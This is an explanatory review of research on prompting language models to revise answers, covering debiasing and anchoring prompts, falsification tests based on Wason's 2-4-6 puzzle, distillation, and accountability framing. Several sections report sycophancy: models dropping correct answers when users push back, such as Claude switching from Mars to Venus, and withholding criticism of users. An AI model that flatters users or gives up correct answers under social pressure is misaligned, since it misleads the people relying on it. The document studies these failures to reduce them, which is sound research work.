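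The results also don't show whether the answers became more accurate, since the debate questions have no agreed answers. A model could score 0 by always saying "yes", but Bhalla and Gligorić checked for this and found a reasonable mix of answers. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, using the five steps, still responded to actual evidence. They measured resistance to a user's opinion before the model had committed to an answer, which is useful but different from measuring whether a model revises an answer it has already given.

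### General instructions to be objective

*CogBias* compared the effects of "debiasing" prompts on four families of bias in GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Its results might appear to show that telling a model to consider the opposite reduces some biases and makes others worse.

| Family of bias | Example | Change with debiasing prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment | Letting money already spent affect a decision | Accuracy fell by 4.4 points |
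| Information processing | Preferring whichever response comes first | Accuracy fell by 1.1 points |
| Social | Filling gaps with stereotypes | Accuracy rose by 5.9 points |
| Response | Picking the first option in a survey | Independence from position rose by 40.5 points |

However, the prompts did not ask for opposing arguments. For the judgment family, the researchers compared giving no instruction with telling the model to think carefully, use only objective facts and evaluate all options fairly. This corresponds to the appeal for objectivity in Lord and colleagues' experiments, which did little to debias people either. The 4.4-point fall is a reason to be wary of such appeals, but it isn't evidence against considering the opposite.

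The gains also need careful interpretation. In the social family, the prompt told models to say "Unknown" if unsure, and the correct answer to the questions that counted was that nobody could tell. In the response family, the debiased version told the model that the options were in random order and also shuffled them. The shuffling may account for part of the 40.5 points, regardless of the instruction's effect.

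The average for the judgment family also hides large differences. The instruction raised accuracy by 6.6 points on framing effects, where the wording of a choice changes the decision, and lowered it by 21 points on hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards. Because "accuracy" here means giving the same answer as without the biasing information, an instruction that changed a model's answers for some unrelated reason could look harmful. Still, a developer who tested such a prompt only on framing would misjudge its effect on other biases.

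*Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions with known answers. In one task, models had to decide whether sentences from meetings of the US central bank favoured tighter or looser monetary policy. The researchers added misleading remarks, such as a claim that most people preferred the wrong answer. Warning GPT-4o about bias raised its average accuracy from 61.5% to 72.0%, but showing it contrasting examples of biased and unbiased reasoning lowered accuracy to 24.5%. When the model rewrote the question to remove the bias before answering, accuracy rose to 92.5%. A version that checked the question repeatedly reached 95.0%.

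These differences are large, even with only 100 questions per condition for GPT-4o. But each question had two options, and the added remark always favoured the wrong one. A model that always rejected the suggested option would have scored 100%, so the test can't distinguish independence from contrariness of the kind that Claude Haiku showed. A fair version would also include remarks that favour the right answer.

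### Prompts against anchoring

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o 62 questions that called for a numerical guess, and gave them a high or low number, the anchor, with each question. They measured anchoring by dividing the difference between the answers given with the high and low anchors by the difference between the anchors themselves, so 0 means no effect and 1 means the answer moved as far as the anchor did. GPT-4 averaged about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for people in an earlier study of the same questions.

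The effect was strongest when the number came from a supposed expert. Lou and Sun used 12 such questions to test four prompts on GPT-4 and GPT-4o: reason step by step, state general principles first, reflect on the answer, and ignore the expert's number. None reliably helped. One question asked for the temperature in Ottawa and gave a forecast of either 60°F or 76°F. GPT-4o's answers differed by 15.3 degrees depending on which forecast it saw, and by 15.6 degrees when it was told to ignore the forecast. Telling GPT-4o to ignore the number halved the gap on one of the 12 questions and doubled it on another.

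None of these prompts had GPT-4 say why the expert's number might be wrong, which is what Mussweiler and colleagues asked the car experts to do. The closest was a fifth method that showed GPT-4 both experts' numbers at once. On eight of the 12 questions, this brought its answer very close to its answer without either. In the Ottawa case it answered 68.5 degrees, compared with 68 without a forecast. But 68 is also halfway between the two forecasts, 60 and 76, so GPT-4 may simply have averaged them. On another question, its answer was 16 without an expert, higher with either expert, and 22 with both, so adding a second number helps only if it lies on the other side of the answer GPT-4 would give without an expert.

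Studies disagree about whether more reasoning reduces anchoring. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that no method removed anchoring, but reasoning reduced it most. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), the reasoning version of a model was never less biased than the non-reasoning version. Only asking the model to restate the anchor before answering reduced anchoring in that study. It did so on all five items when the models' results were combined, although it increased anchoring in DeepSeek-V3. All five items would change in the same direction by chance one time in 16, so the finding is little more than a reason to run a larger test.

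Anchoring is not always a mistake. A weather forecaster's prediction is evidence about the weather, and a model that ignored it completely would be reasoning badly. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) therefore measures the influence of irrelevant and informative numbers separately. A good method should reduce the influence of irrelevant numbers without changing that of informative ones. The paper's conclusion, stated in its title, is that asking models for several estimates, the part of Herzog and Hertwig's method that is easiest to copy, does not uniformly reduce bias.

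### The question as a hint

The main problem with telling a model to argue against its answer is that the request, like "Are you sure?", hints that the answer was wrong. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) suggests that a model trained to satisfy users may accept such a doubt simply because it can't refute it. But taking the hint can also be reasonable if users tend to make the request when an answer is wrong.

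Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and users ask "Could you be wrong?" after a tenth of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. In 1,000 conversations, users ask it after 90 right answers and 50 wrong ones. Only about 64% of the questioned answers are right, so the model has good reason to be less confident when a user asks. If a developer instead adds the question automatically after every answer, the model's context contains the same words, but they give no information about whether the answer is right, and the model is still right 90% of the time.

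Reasoning models can also abandon a correct answer after simple questioning. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) calls this type of failure "self-doubt" and illustrates it with GPT-5.1. In another example, Claude 4.5 correctly identified Mars as the Red Planet, then changed its answer to Venus when the user said that most people disagreed and asked whether it was sure. These examples were chosen to illustrate types of failure, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

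Asking a model only for objections to its answer can do damage even if the model ignores the hint that the answer is wrong. A fluent model can find something to say against almost any claim, so the context will then contain new arguments against the answer and no new ones for it. Those arguments can influence the model's next answer whether its first one was right or wrong.

The number of objections may therefore matter for models too, though probably not for the same reason as in people. Someone who struggles to find a tenth objection may conclude that their view was sound. A model can often produce the tenth as easily as the first, and the text may not show that the objections are getting worse. Hills suggests that users may want to keep asking until the model has nothing left to criticise. He found that repeating the question about a moral dilemma eventually brought up a less familiar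 bias that the first reply had missed. Repeated asking makes sense for a user collecting considerations, but it seems risky if the model then has to decide whether to change its answer.

### Asking for both sides

The obvious remedy is to ask for the best case on each side before asking for a decision. If the same question follows every answer, the user can also say so in the prompt, which gives the model less reason to treat the question as a complaint. The prompt could read: "I ask this after every answer, and many of them are right. Give the strongest reason to think your answer is correct and the strongest reason to think it is wrong. Change your answer only if the second reason is better."

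The support for this is indirect. Bhalla and Gligorić's prompt made models consider the user's premise and its opposite, and Lou and Sun's most successful method showed both numbers. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tested another form of comparison by having ChatGPT agents accept or reject six gambles together instead of one at a time. With the gambles presented together, the study's conditions differed only where the possible gain and loss were equal. None of these studies compared a two-sided prompt with a bare "Could you be wrong?" on answers the model had already given, so they don't show whether asking for both sides reduces false retractions.

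The order of the arguments in a two-sided prompt can still affect the result. When the models in *CogBias* chose between two responses from AI systems, the order determined the choice in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini and 66% for Qwen. A developer can run the prompt twice, with the case for the answer first in one run and last in the other, and accept a change only if both runs agree on it. This should prevent some false retractions, but it requires extra computation and will probably miss some corrections.

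For numerical estimates, a developer can ask the model for a second estimate and average it with the first, as Herzog and Hertwig did, so that a bad objection moves the answer only half as far. Yes-or-no answers can't be averaged, so the developer should let the model switch its answer only if its correction and false-retraction rates meet the break-even condition at its existing accuracy.

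## Telling the model to look for evidence against its hypothesis

A model that argues against its own answer can draw only on its training and context. If it can also run a test, it can learn something new. For example, a coding agent can run the program it has just written, and a research assistant can look up a record. A developer can ask such a model for a test that might prove it wrong. This should be safer than asking for objections, because a right answer will pass a reliable test.

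Since 1960, psychologists have used a number puzzle to study how people choose tests of their hypotheses. Researchers have also given versions of it to language models, with and without prompts adapted from the human studies.

### The 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a simple rule and asked them to discover it. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fit. When they felt highly confident, they announced a rule. The correct rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

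Suppose a student thinks the rule is "even numbers going up by two". The sets 8-10-12 and 20-22-24 both fit this hypothesis and get a yes. The student could keep getting yes forever by testing sets like these, because every set that fits the hypothesis also fits the real rule. If the student tries 1-2-3 instead, the hypothesis predicts a no. The answer is yes, so the hypothesis is wrong.

Some sets that don't fit the hypothesis are less decisive. The set 6-4-2 gets a no, as the hypothesis predicts, so the student learns that order may matter but has no reason to give up "even numbers going up by two".

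Only six students got the rule right on their first announcement. They averaged 1.79 sets that conflicted with their stated ideas for every set that fit those ideas, compared with 0.24 for the 22 students whose first announcement was wrong. They also tried more sets before announcing a rule (8.0 on average, compared with 3.7), so patience may explain some of their success.

Students did not always drop a rule after being told it was wrong. In more than half of cases, the next set of numbers they proposed still fit the rejected rule. Some students only reworded the rule. One first announced that each number was two more than the last. She then announced, in turn, three rules that are almost the same: the middle number is the average of the other two, neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount, and the same number is added each time. Counting every rewording as a revision would give her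 too much credit, and the same applies to a model that rephrases its claim.

### When a confirming test is the right one

In 1987 the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out that testing a case that fits a hypothesis can also prove the hypothesis wrong. Whether a case that fits or one that doesn't can do this depends on how the hypothesis relates to the real rule. The examples below again use the rule "increasing numbers".

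| Hypothesis | Relation to the rule | A test that proves it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Increasing even numbers" | Too narrow | 1-2-3, which breaks the hypothesis but gets a yes |
| "Three different numbers" | Too broad | 6-4-2, which fits the hypothesis but gets a no |
| "Three even numbers" | Partly overlapping | Either of these |

Wason's puzzle leads people to hypotheses that are too narrow, so confirming tests can't help them. But someone whose hypothesis is too broad needs confirming tests, so telling them to look only for exceptions would lead them away from the answer.

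### Two methods that help people

In *Dual-Goal*, a successful variant of the puzzle, people look for two rules at once. The experimenter calls sets that fit the original rule "DAX" and all other sets "MED". A set that would have got a "no" in the standard version is now an example of the MED rule, so people may be more willing to learn from it. *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process* (Branchini, Burro and Bianchi, 2023) reports that about 60% of people find the DAX rule on their first attempt, compared with around 20% in the standard puzzle.

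Branchini and her co-authors tested a second method, *Think-in-Opposites*, on 120 people. They explained the method to half the participants using shapes, to avoid giving away anything about numbers. If all the shapes in the example have straight sides, the person tries a set with curved sides. If that set also fits the rule, the rule doesn't depend on straight sides, and the person moves on to another feature. In the number puzzle, 78% of the trained group found the rule within three announcements, compared with 37% of the untrained group. Of the 60 people in each group, 27 in the trained group and 3 in the untrained group were right on their first announcement.

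The training also told people to list the example's features and examine them one at a time, which might have helped on its own. Branchini, Bianchi and Burro (2025), in *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task*, therefore added a group that only analysed the features. They report that thinking in opposites nearly doubled the success rate, and that the improvement didn't come from testing more sets.

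### The same methods on language models

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) tried both methods on eight models in *Failing to Falsify*. They ran the three Qwen3 models with and without a reasoning mode, which made eleven combinations of model and mode.

Each model received three numbers that fit a hidden rule, then alternated for 45 rounds between stating its best guess at the rule and proposing a new set of three. It was told whether each set fit the rule, but not whether its guesses were right. Every starting set fit four possible rules. For example, 97, 67, 37 fits "all prime", "all positive", "never increasing", and "at least one prime". The researchers used 20 starting sets and tested each with all four of its rules as the hidden rule, which gave 80 episodes per combination.

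To measure confirmation bias, they used another model to turn each guess into a short program that checked whether the next proposed set fit the guess. They then divided the number of sets that didn't fit by the number that did. With the ordinary prompt, this ratio ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so in every combination most proposed sets fit the guess.

The Think-in-Opposites prompt told the model to pick one feature of the example, imagine a set that was opposite in that respect, and test it. It also advised testing both sets that confirmed the current idea and sets that contradicted it. The Dual-Goal prompt asked for a DAX rule and a MED rule, and the feedback used those names instead of "yes" and "no".

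Jhaveri and colleagues report that these prompts raised the rate of rule discovery from 42% to 56%, averaged over both methods, but only for the six combinations with reasoning. The other five combinations did much worse, and Dual-Goal lowered their performance further. The table gives averages calculated from the results for each model.

| | Rule found, with reasoning | Wrong first guess later put right, with reasoning | Rule found, without reasoning | Wrong first guess later put right, without reasoning |
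|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 42% | 35% | 19% | 8% |
| Think-in-Opposites | 55% | 50% | 25% | 16% |
| Dual-Goal | 57% | 52% | 13% | 5% |

Across all eleven combinations, the discovery rate was about 32% with the ordinary prompt, 41% with Think-in-Opposites and 37% with Dual-Goal. According to the paper's text, Think-in-Opposites improved success in every combination, but the results table shows no change for Qwen3-8B without reasoning, which stayed at 6%.

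With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o never recovered from a wrong first guess. Its first guess was right in 9 of 80 episodes. In the other 71, it didn't find the right rule within 45 rounds, although it received a truthful answer about every set it proposed. As in DERELAB, new information helped little because the model didn't act on it.

The models without reasoning were also told to reply in only one line, so they had nowhere to write down a feature and its opposite before proposing a set. They might have benefited more from Think-in-Opposites if they could have written out the steps. A developer who wants a short reply can let the model work through the test first and hide that part from the user.

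### Did better tests cause the improvement?

Combinations with a higher ratio of conflicting to fitting sets tended to find the rule more often, and both prompts usually raised that ratio in reasoning modes. Better tests therefore plausibly helped, but some results don't fit that explanation.

Turning on reasoning raised the success rates of all three Qwen3 models but also made their tests more confirmatory. Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33% to 41%, while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. For QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, Think-in-Opposites raised the success rate from 50% to 59% and left the ratio almost unchanged. Models can evidently get better at this task without testing more sets that conflict with their guesses.

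In other cases, the ratio rose but success barely changed. In a shorter version, Jhaveri and colleagues gave three reasoning models a list of candidate rules and told them that each was equally likely. Think-in-Opposites roughly doubled the ratio for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, but Qwen3-14B's success rate stayed at 79% and Qwen3-32B's rose only from 77% to 79%. The researchers suggest that this version was too easy for the choice of tests to matter much.

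Klayman and Ha's objection applies here too. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge it but keep Wason's measure, arguing that their hidden rules are generally broad. Some are narrow, however, such as "all cube numbers". If a model guesses "at least one odd number" when the rule is "all cube numbers", it can refute its guess by testing 1-2-3, which fits the guess but gets a no. Wason's measure would count this useful test as a sign of confirmation bias.

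Dual-Goal's effect depended heavily on the type of rule. On rules about sign, such as "all negative", it raised the average success of reasoning modes from 14% to 72%. On rules about number properties, such as "all prime numbers", it lowered success from 65% to 57%. The researchers conclude that the effects of the two prompts weren't concentrated in one category, but about 70% of Dual-Goal's overall gain came from the sign rules. (These percentages are approximate because the category figures add up to slightly lower totals than the main results.) Perhaps having to describe a second kind of set made models more likely to try changing the signs. A developer shouldn't expect a gain of that size on other problems.

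Extra computation may also account for part of the improvement. Think-in-Opposites made Qwen3-8B write about 58% more text per turn in reasoning mode, and three other reasoning models also wrote more. But QwQ-32B improved while writing less, so length can't be the whole explanation. A fair control would give models a neutral instruction that produced equally long reasoning.

The experiment's main limitation for studying revision is that it counts a model as successful if any of its guesses is right, even if the model abandons that guess in the next round. The 50% and 52% in the table are therefore upper limits on the correction rate at the end of an episode, and the experiment gives no false-retraction rate. A prompt that only made the guesses more varied would also raise the score, since a model has dozens of chances to name the rule. Wason asked students to announce a rule only when they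 felt highly confident, which makes a lucky guess less likely.

Because the episodes continued after the first right guess, researchers could get the missing numbers from the transcripts by counting how often a model dropped the right rule and how often its final guess was right. This would show whether looking for contrary evidence helped models decide when to stop as well as when to change their guesses.

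### Training the behaviour into a model

Because a prompt has to be included every time, Jhaveri and colleagues tried to make the behaviour permanent through *distillation*, which trains one model to imitate the output of another, or of the same model under a different prompt. They had a model play training episodes with the Think-in-Opposites prompt and recorded 72,000 of its test turns, including its reasoning. They then replaced the prompt with the ordinary one and trained a model to produce the same responses. The training and test episodes used different hidden rules.

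| Reasoning model | Before training | With the prompt, no training | After training, ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained on its own output | 21% | 36% | 35% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on its own output | 41% | 61% | 64% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on Qwen3-32B's output | 21% | 36% | 59% |

Training reproduced almost all of the prompt's benefit, although the gain for Qwen3-8B trained on its own output fell just short of statistical significance. Qwen3-8B improved most when it imitated Qwen3-32B. Part of that gain came from having a better teacher, since Qwen3-8B reached 44% even when it imitated Qwen3-32B's behaviour under the ordinary prompt. The training changed the models' scores on school mathematics by at most about two points.

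The researchers tested whether the behaviour carried over to a different problem by using the Blicket test, which psychologists developed to study causal reasoning in children. A machine turns on when certain objects, called "blickets", are placed on it in the right combination. The model chooses objects to put on the machine, sees whether it turns on, and has to name both the blickets and the rule, which might require all the blickets or at least one.

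A version of the Think-in-Opposites prompt written for the Blicket test improved all five reasoning models tested, by between 2 and 29 points. Models without reasoning barely changed on average. Training on the number puzzle transferred well to the Blicket test in only one case. Qwen3-32B trained on its own output rose from 57% to 77%, still short of the 86% it reached with the prompt. Qwen3-8B trained the same way rose from 32% to 34%, which could easily be chance.

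A final experiment comes closer to ordinary self-correction. Models tried problems from AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, and Beyond AIME, a harder problem set. Whenever an answer was wrong, the researchers told the model so and asked it to review its work and try again, up to five times. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. Qwen3-8B solved 33% of the AIME problems without the number-puzzle training and 60% with it. On Beyond AIME, its score rose from 30% to 40%. Qwen3-32B gained 7 percentage points on AIME and 2 on Beyond AIME, but neither gain was statistically significant.

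This suggests that training on one kind of revision may help with another, at least in a small model. But as in the studies that Huang and colleagues criticised, the researchers challenged only wrong answers, so the model never had the chance to retract a right one. The experiment also doesn't test whether the trained model could find its own mistakes, because the researchers told it which answers were wrong.

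### Evidence from newer models

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) introduces a word version of the puzzle that takes Klayman and Ha's objection into account. A model might see three vertebrates when the hidden rule is "animals". Its first hypothesis will probably be too narrow, in which case only an example outside the hypothesis can prove it wrong. The model states its current hypothesis before each test and has 20 turns to find the rule.

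They tested 12 models on 100 of these games. GPT-5.2-Chat did best, succeeding in 75% of games, and only 27% of its tests fit its current hypothesis. Models without reasoning succeeded in at most 41% of games, and 66% to 82% of their tests fit their current hypothesis. The more a model relied on confirming tests, the less often it tended to succeed (rank correlation −0.78).

Even with reasoning, GPT-5-Nano found the rule in only 12% of games. Reasoning made Qwen3's tests more confirmatory, which suggests that its effect depends on the model or the task. Bertolazzi and colleagues compared models without changing the prompt, so their results don't establish that telling a weaker model to look for exceptions would close the gap. They do suggest that newer reasoning models may need the instruction less. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model that Jhaveri and colleagues tested, found 73% of rules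 without help and only 78% with either method.

### Choosing a test outside the puzzle

Suppose a program crashes on some files, and a model claims that accented letters in the file names cause the crashes. If the real cause is any character outside the English alphabet, the program will crash on every file name with an accent, and the claim will look right. Trying a file name in unaccented Greek letters would reveal that the claim is too narrow. But if only the letter "é" causes the crash, the claim is too broad, and the model should try a file name with a different accented letter.

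Since nobody knows beforehand which mistake the model has made, the prompt should ask for both kinds of test. It could read: "Name one case that should crash if you are right and one that should not. Choose the cases most likely to prove you wrong, and write down what you expect. Run both, then keep or change your explanation." Writing down the prediction makes it harder for the model to reinterpret a surprising result. This proposed wording is based on Klayman and Ha's argument and wasn't tested in the experiments above.

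The feedback in the number puzzle was always accurate, but a real test can fail because of a broken connection or a mistake in the test itself. Suppose a model is right in 950 of 1,000 claims, and a test contradicts all 50 wrong claims but also 5% of the right ones. The test will contradict about 48 right claims, so almost half of its contradictions will be mistaken. When a result is unexpected, the model should repeat the test or confirm the result in another way before giving up the claim.

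## Telling the model it must answer to an unknown audience

For the many claims that have no quick test, a developer could try accountability, by telling the model that reviewers will ask it to justify its answer. In people, the effect depends on who the audience is and when the person learns about it, and accountability can worsen judgment if it is set up carelessly. No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of an unknown audience on a model, although the literature is growing so fast that one could easily go unnoticed. For now, a developer has to rely on the human research and a few studies of related questions.

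### How accountability changes people's thinking

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their views on four disputed policies, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. They promised one group complete confidentiality. Everyone else expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some knew nothing about that participant's views, some expected a consistent liberal, and some expected a consistent conservative. The study also varied whether people wrote down their thoughts before or after rating the policies.

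People who expected to answer to a liberal or a conservative shifted their stated views towards that person's. Those who didn't know their audience's views thought in more complex ways, provided they had not yet committed to a position. Accountable people who had already committed to a position spent most of their effort defending it.

The researchers scored complexity on a seven-point scale. Someone who only called the death penalty barbaric scored 1, while someone who thought that some crimes deserved it but worried about executing an innocent person scored 3. A high score shows that a person has considered more than one side. But these policy questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show whether people with high scores were right more often.

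Tetlock and colleagues argue that people conform to a known audience's views because it saves effort. They can't do this with an unknown audience, so they try to anticipate objections from several directions. Once they have taken a position, changing it could make them look weak, so they look for reasons why they were right. Tetlock told the journalist Beck (2017) that some people who conform "snap back" to their old view when the audience disappears.

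Everyone in the 1989 experiment learned about the audience before rating the policies. An earlier experiment by Tetlock varied the timing of the announcement. People read evidence from a murder trial and tended to give too much weight to whatever came first. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's early work, accountability prevented this only if people knew about it before seeing the evidence.

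Accountability can also improve accuracy. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) cites a 1987 experiment in which accountable people predicted others' answers to a personality test more accurately and with more realistic confidence. But in the paper's own experiment, with 160 students, accountability increased the influence of irrelevant facts. In one task, the students predicted someone's grades from the number of hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. Some also received irrelevant facts, such as how often he played tennis. These facts pulled the predictions towards the average, especially among students who expected to justify their predictions. Accountable students also responded more strongly to additional relevant facts, so they weren't just avoiding extreme answers. They used more of the information but were no better at judging which parts mattered.

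*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) notes that accountability can also make people more susceptible to plausible but wrong arguments. *Do the Right Thing* studied advertising staff in a simulated meeting and found that accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that the people they answered to would accept, even when other information was more accurate.

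Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research to establish when accountability reduces bias, when it does nothing and when it makes bias worse. It helps mainly under four conditions:

- People don't know the audience's views.
- They learn about the audience before they commit themselves.
- They expect the audience to judge how they reached their decision, and not how it turned out.
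- They accept that the audience has a legitimate reason to ask.

### Accountability for failing projects

Research on failing projects is closer to the problem of revising a claim, because the people involved have already made a choice. Accountability can make them stick to it. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers put the most money into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. But McNamara (2002) cites a 1998 experiment in which closer monitoring reduced this kind of commitment.

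Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways of getting people to stop investing in a losing course of action. It helped to set a minimum target in advance, with a change of policy if the project missed it, and to make failure less threatening. Judging people on how they made the decision also helped, but judging them on the outcome did not. Unlike people judged on results, those judged on their method can drop the project and still look competent.

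However, the finding about process and outcome may not be reliable. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat it. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) followed the original procedure as closely as they could, then tried a stronger form of accountability, and found no effect either time. *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?* (Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt, 2023) reports that neither kind of accountability changed people's tendency to avoid losses in the first two experiments. A developer therefore has better reasons to hide the audience's views and mention the audience early than to insist that the audience will judge the process.

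### Writing the conditions into a prompt

Each condition has a counterpart in the wording or position of a sentence. The examples here are illustrations that nobody appears to have tested.

| Condition | A prompt that meets it | A prompt that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown views | "Reviewers will ask you to justify your answer. You do not know what they think about this question." | "A reviewer who believes the answer is B will ask you to justify yours." |
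| Early announcement | The sentence about reviewers comes before the question. | The sentence comes after the model has answered. |
| Judged on process | "They will assess how you weighed the evidence on each side." | "They will assess only whether you got it right." |
| Legitimate reason | "They check these answers because doctors rely on them." | "We are watching everything you write." |

A description of the reviewers can reveal their views. From "reviewers from an environmental charity", the model can infer what they probably think of a new coal mine, even if the prompt adds that their opinions are unknown. The user is also an audience, and may have revealed an opinion in the question. In that case, a sentence about unknown reviewers adds a second audience without removing the first.

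This method is awkward for revision because the developer must announce the audience early, before the model has made a claim to take back. If the developer waits until the model has answered, the prompt resembles the situation in which people defend what they have already said. As a compromise, the developer can announce the audience at the start and ask for a review later, although the model will still have stated a claim by then.

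Simonson and Staw's other two strategies suggest additions that might help. To set a target in advance, the developer could write, "With your answer, state what finding would make you change it." To make failure less threatening, the developer could add to the later request, "The reviewers will think equally well of a justified correction and a justified decision to keep your answer." Mentioning only the correction would encourage the model to retract correct answers.

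Models may also take a sentence about reviewers as a sign that they are being tested. A developer can at least make the sentence true by having people check a random sample of the answers and ask for reasons. The developer can also use these checks to find out whether the prompt is working.

### A model responsible for an investment

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) reports the closest experiment on a model's own decisions. It adapts Staw's 1976 experiment on escalation of commitment, with 6,500 trials across four studies, all using OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. One condition included accountability, though the paper wasn't testing it as a remedy.

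In the first study, o4-mini played a finance executive who gave $10 million to one of two company divisions. The researchers then told it that senior management was watching its performance closely and that its job depended on sound judgment. Five years later in the story, it had to divide another $20 million between the same divisions. In the comparison condition, it played a new executive who had inherited a predecessor's choice and faced no such scrutiny. Each figure in the table is the average amount of the $20 million, over 500 trials, that it gave to the division that had received the first investment.

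| | That division had done badly | That division had done well |
|---|---|---|
| The model made the first investment and faced scrutiny | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| The model inherited the first investment | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

After a bad result, o4-mini gave the failing division $0.53 million less as the executive under scrutiny than as the newcomer. Fox and Staw had found the opposite tendency in people with insecure jobs. But o4-mini's result isn't evidence that scrutiny helps models, because the two conditions also differed in who had made the first investment. The effect was also small, less than 3% of the budget. And since o4-mini gave the failing division only about a quarter of the money in both conditions, there was little escalation for scrutiny to reduce.

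Barkett and colleagues contrast this behaviour with human escalation, but people may behave in much the same way. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection (2021)* tried to replicate Staw's experiment with 365 participants, who simply invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment (2025)*, however, found partial support for Staw's result.

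In the second study, o4-mini advised an executive who had made the first investment and now proposed a plan for the new money. In 500 trials, o4-mini never supported a plan to reinvest in the same division after a bad result. This looks like independence, because the proposal had made the executive's preference clear. The other results are harder to interpret, because the paper describes its measure both as support for escalation and as support for whatever the executive proposed. If it measures support for the proposal, o4-mini also rejected 87.4% of plans to move money out of a failing division, although it had moved money out when it made the decision itself.

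In the third study, two instances exchanged three rounds of messages about a failing investment. They escalated in 99.2% of 251 trials when they decided together as peers, but in only 46.2% of 249 trials when one decided and the other advised. In the first study, by contrast, o4-mini acting alone under scrutiny never gave the failing division more than $8 million of the $20 million. Perhaps each peer learned the other's view from the messages and went along with it.

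However, the paper's figures for this study can't all be right. It reports that the consumer division received an average share of 46.2% in one group and 99.2% in the other, the same numbers as the escalation rates. Two groups of that size would average about 73% overall, but the paper gives 48.7%. Someone should check the data before anyone relies on the difference between peers and advisers.

The fourth study added strong personal pressure by having o4-mini play an executive who had championed a declining division for more than two decades. The character held stock options tied to the division, feared losing the job, was going through a divorce and had a child's tuition to pay. Over 2,000 trials, o4-mini gave the division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget, and in 97.45% of trials it gave at least 60%. The study had no comparison group without these pressures, so it can't show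 how much any of them mattered. The stock options alone would give the character a selfish reason to support the division. Even so, the result is a good reason to leave threats to a model's job or reputation out of a prompt about reviewers.

### Audiences with known views

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models judge someone's behaviour differently when that person is the user. Seven models responded to 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In one version, the models commented on the actions of an unnamed narrator. In the other, the models received the same post as a message from the user.

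Models often criticised the narrator's behaviour but did not criticise the user for the same behaviour. The share of criticisms withheld in this way ranged from 27.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 46.3% for Llama 3.3 70B. The reverse was rare. GPT-5, for example, withheld 40.6% of its criticisms but criticised only 3.5% of the users whose behaviour it had accepted in the narrator. Telling the models that the user had been feeling lonely raised the rate of withheld criticism by another 12.9 percentage points on average.

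Some of this gap may arise because the researchers asked for comments on the narrator's actions, whereas the user's message contained only the post. People who hear such a story from a friend may also offer sympathy unless the friend asks for a verdict. A fairer comparison would ask for an opinion in the same way in both versions.

Li and colleagues also used 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions. Models that had disagreed with an opinion seldom switched to full agreement when the user expressed it. They more often conceded part of the argument or avoided taking a position, particularly if the prompt indicated that the user was upset. Green et al. (2000), in *Coping with accountability cross-pressures*, studied similar evasion in people, who may pass a decision to someone else or put it off. A developer who counted only full agreement with the user would miss the models' partial concessions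 and evasions.

The obvious remedy is to tell the model not to go along with the user. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three models with 12,165 questions based on real web searches. The models could answer yes, no or uncertain. In some prompts, the user also stated a belief, such as "I think the answer is Yes." Others included an instruction not to accommodate the user's view unless the facts supported it, along with rules for when to choose each answer.

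The table shows the percentage of right answers. The last two columns average the results for right and wrong user beliefs, as if users were right half the time.

| Model | No stated belief | Stated belief | Stated belief and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 53% | 54% | 55% |
| Qwen-Plus, with reasoning | 61% | 64% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52% | 48% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 57% | 59% | 54% |
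| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 44% | 47% | 40% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, with reasoning | 63% | 68% | 64% |

The instruction lowered accuracy for DeepSeek and Doubao and barely changed it for Qwen. But it made Qwen with reasoning much more independent of the user. This model's accuracy rose from 56.1% to 63.3% when the user was wrong and fell from 71.0% to 64.4% when the user was right.

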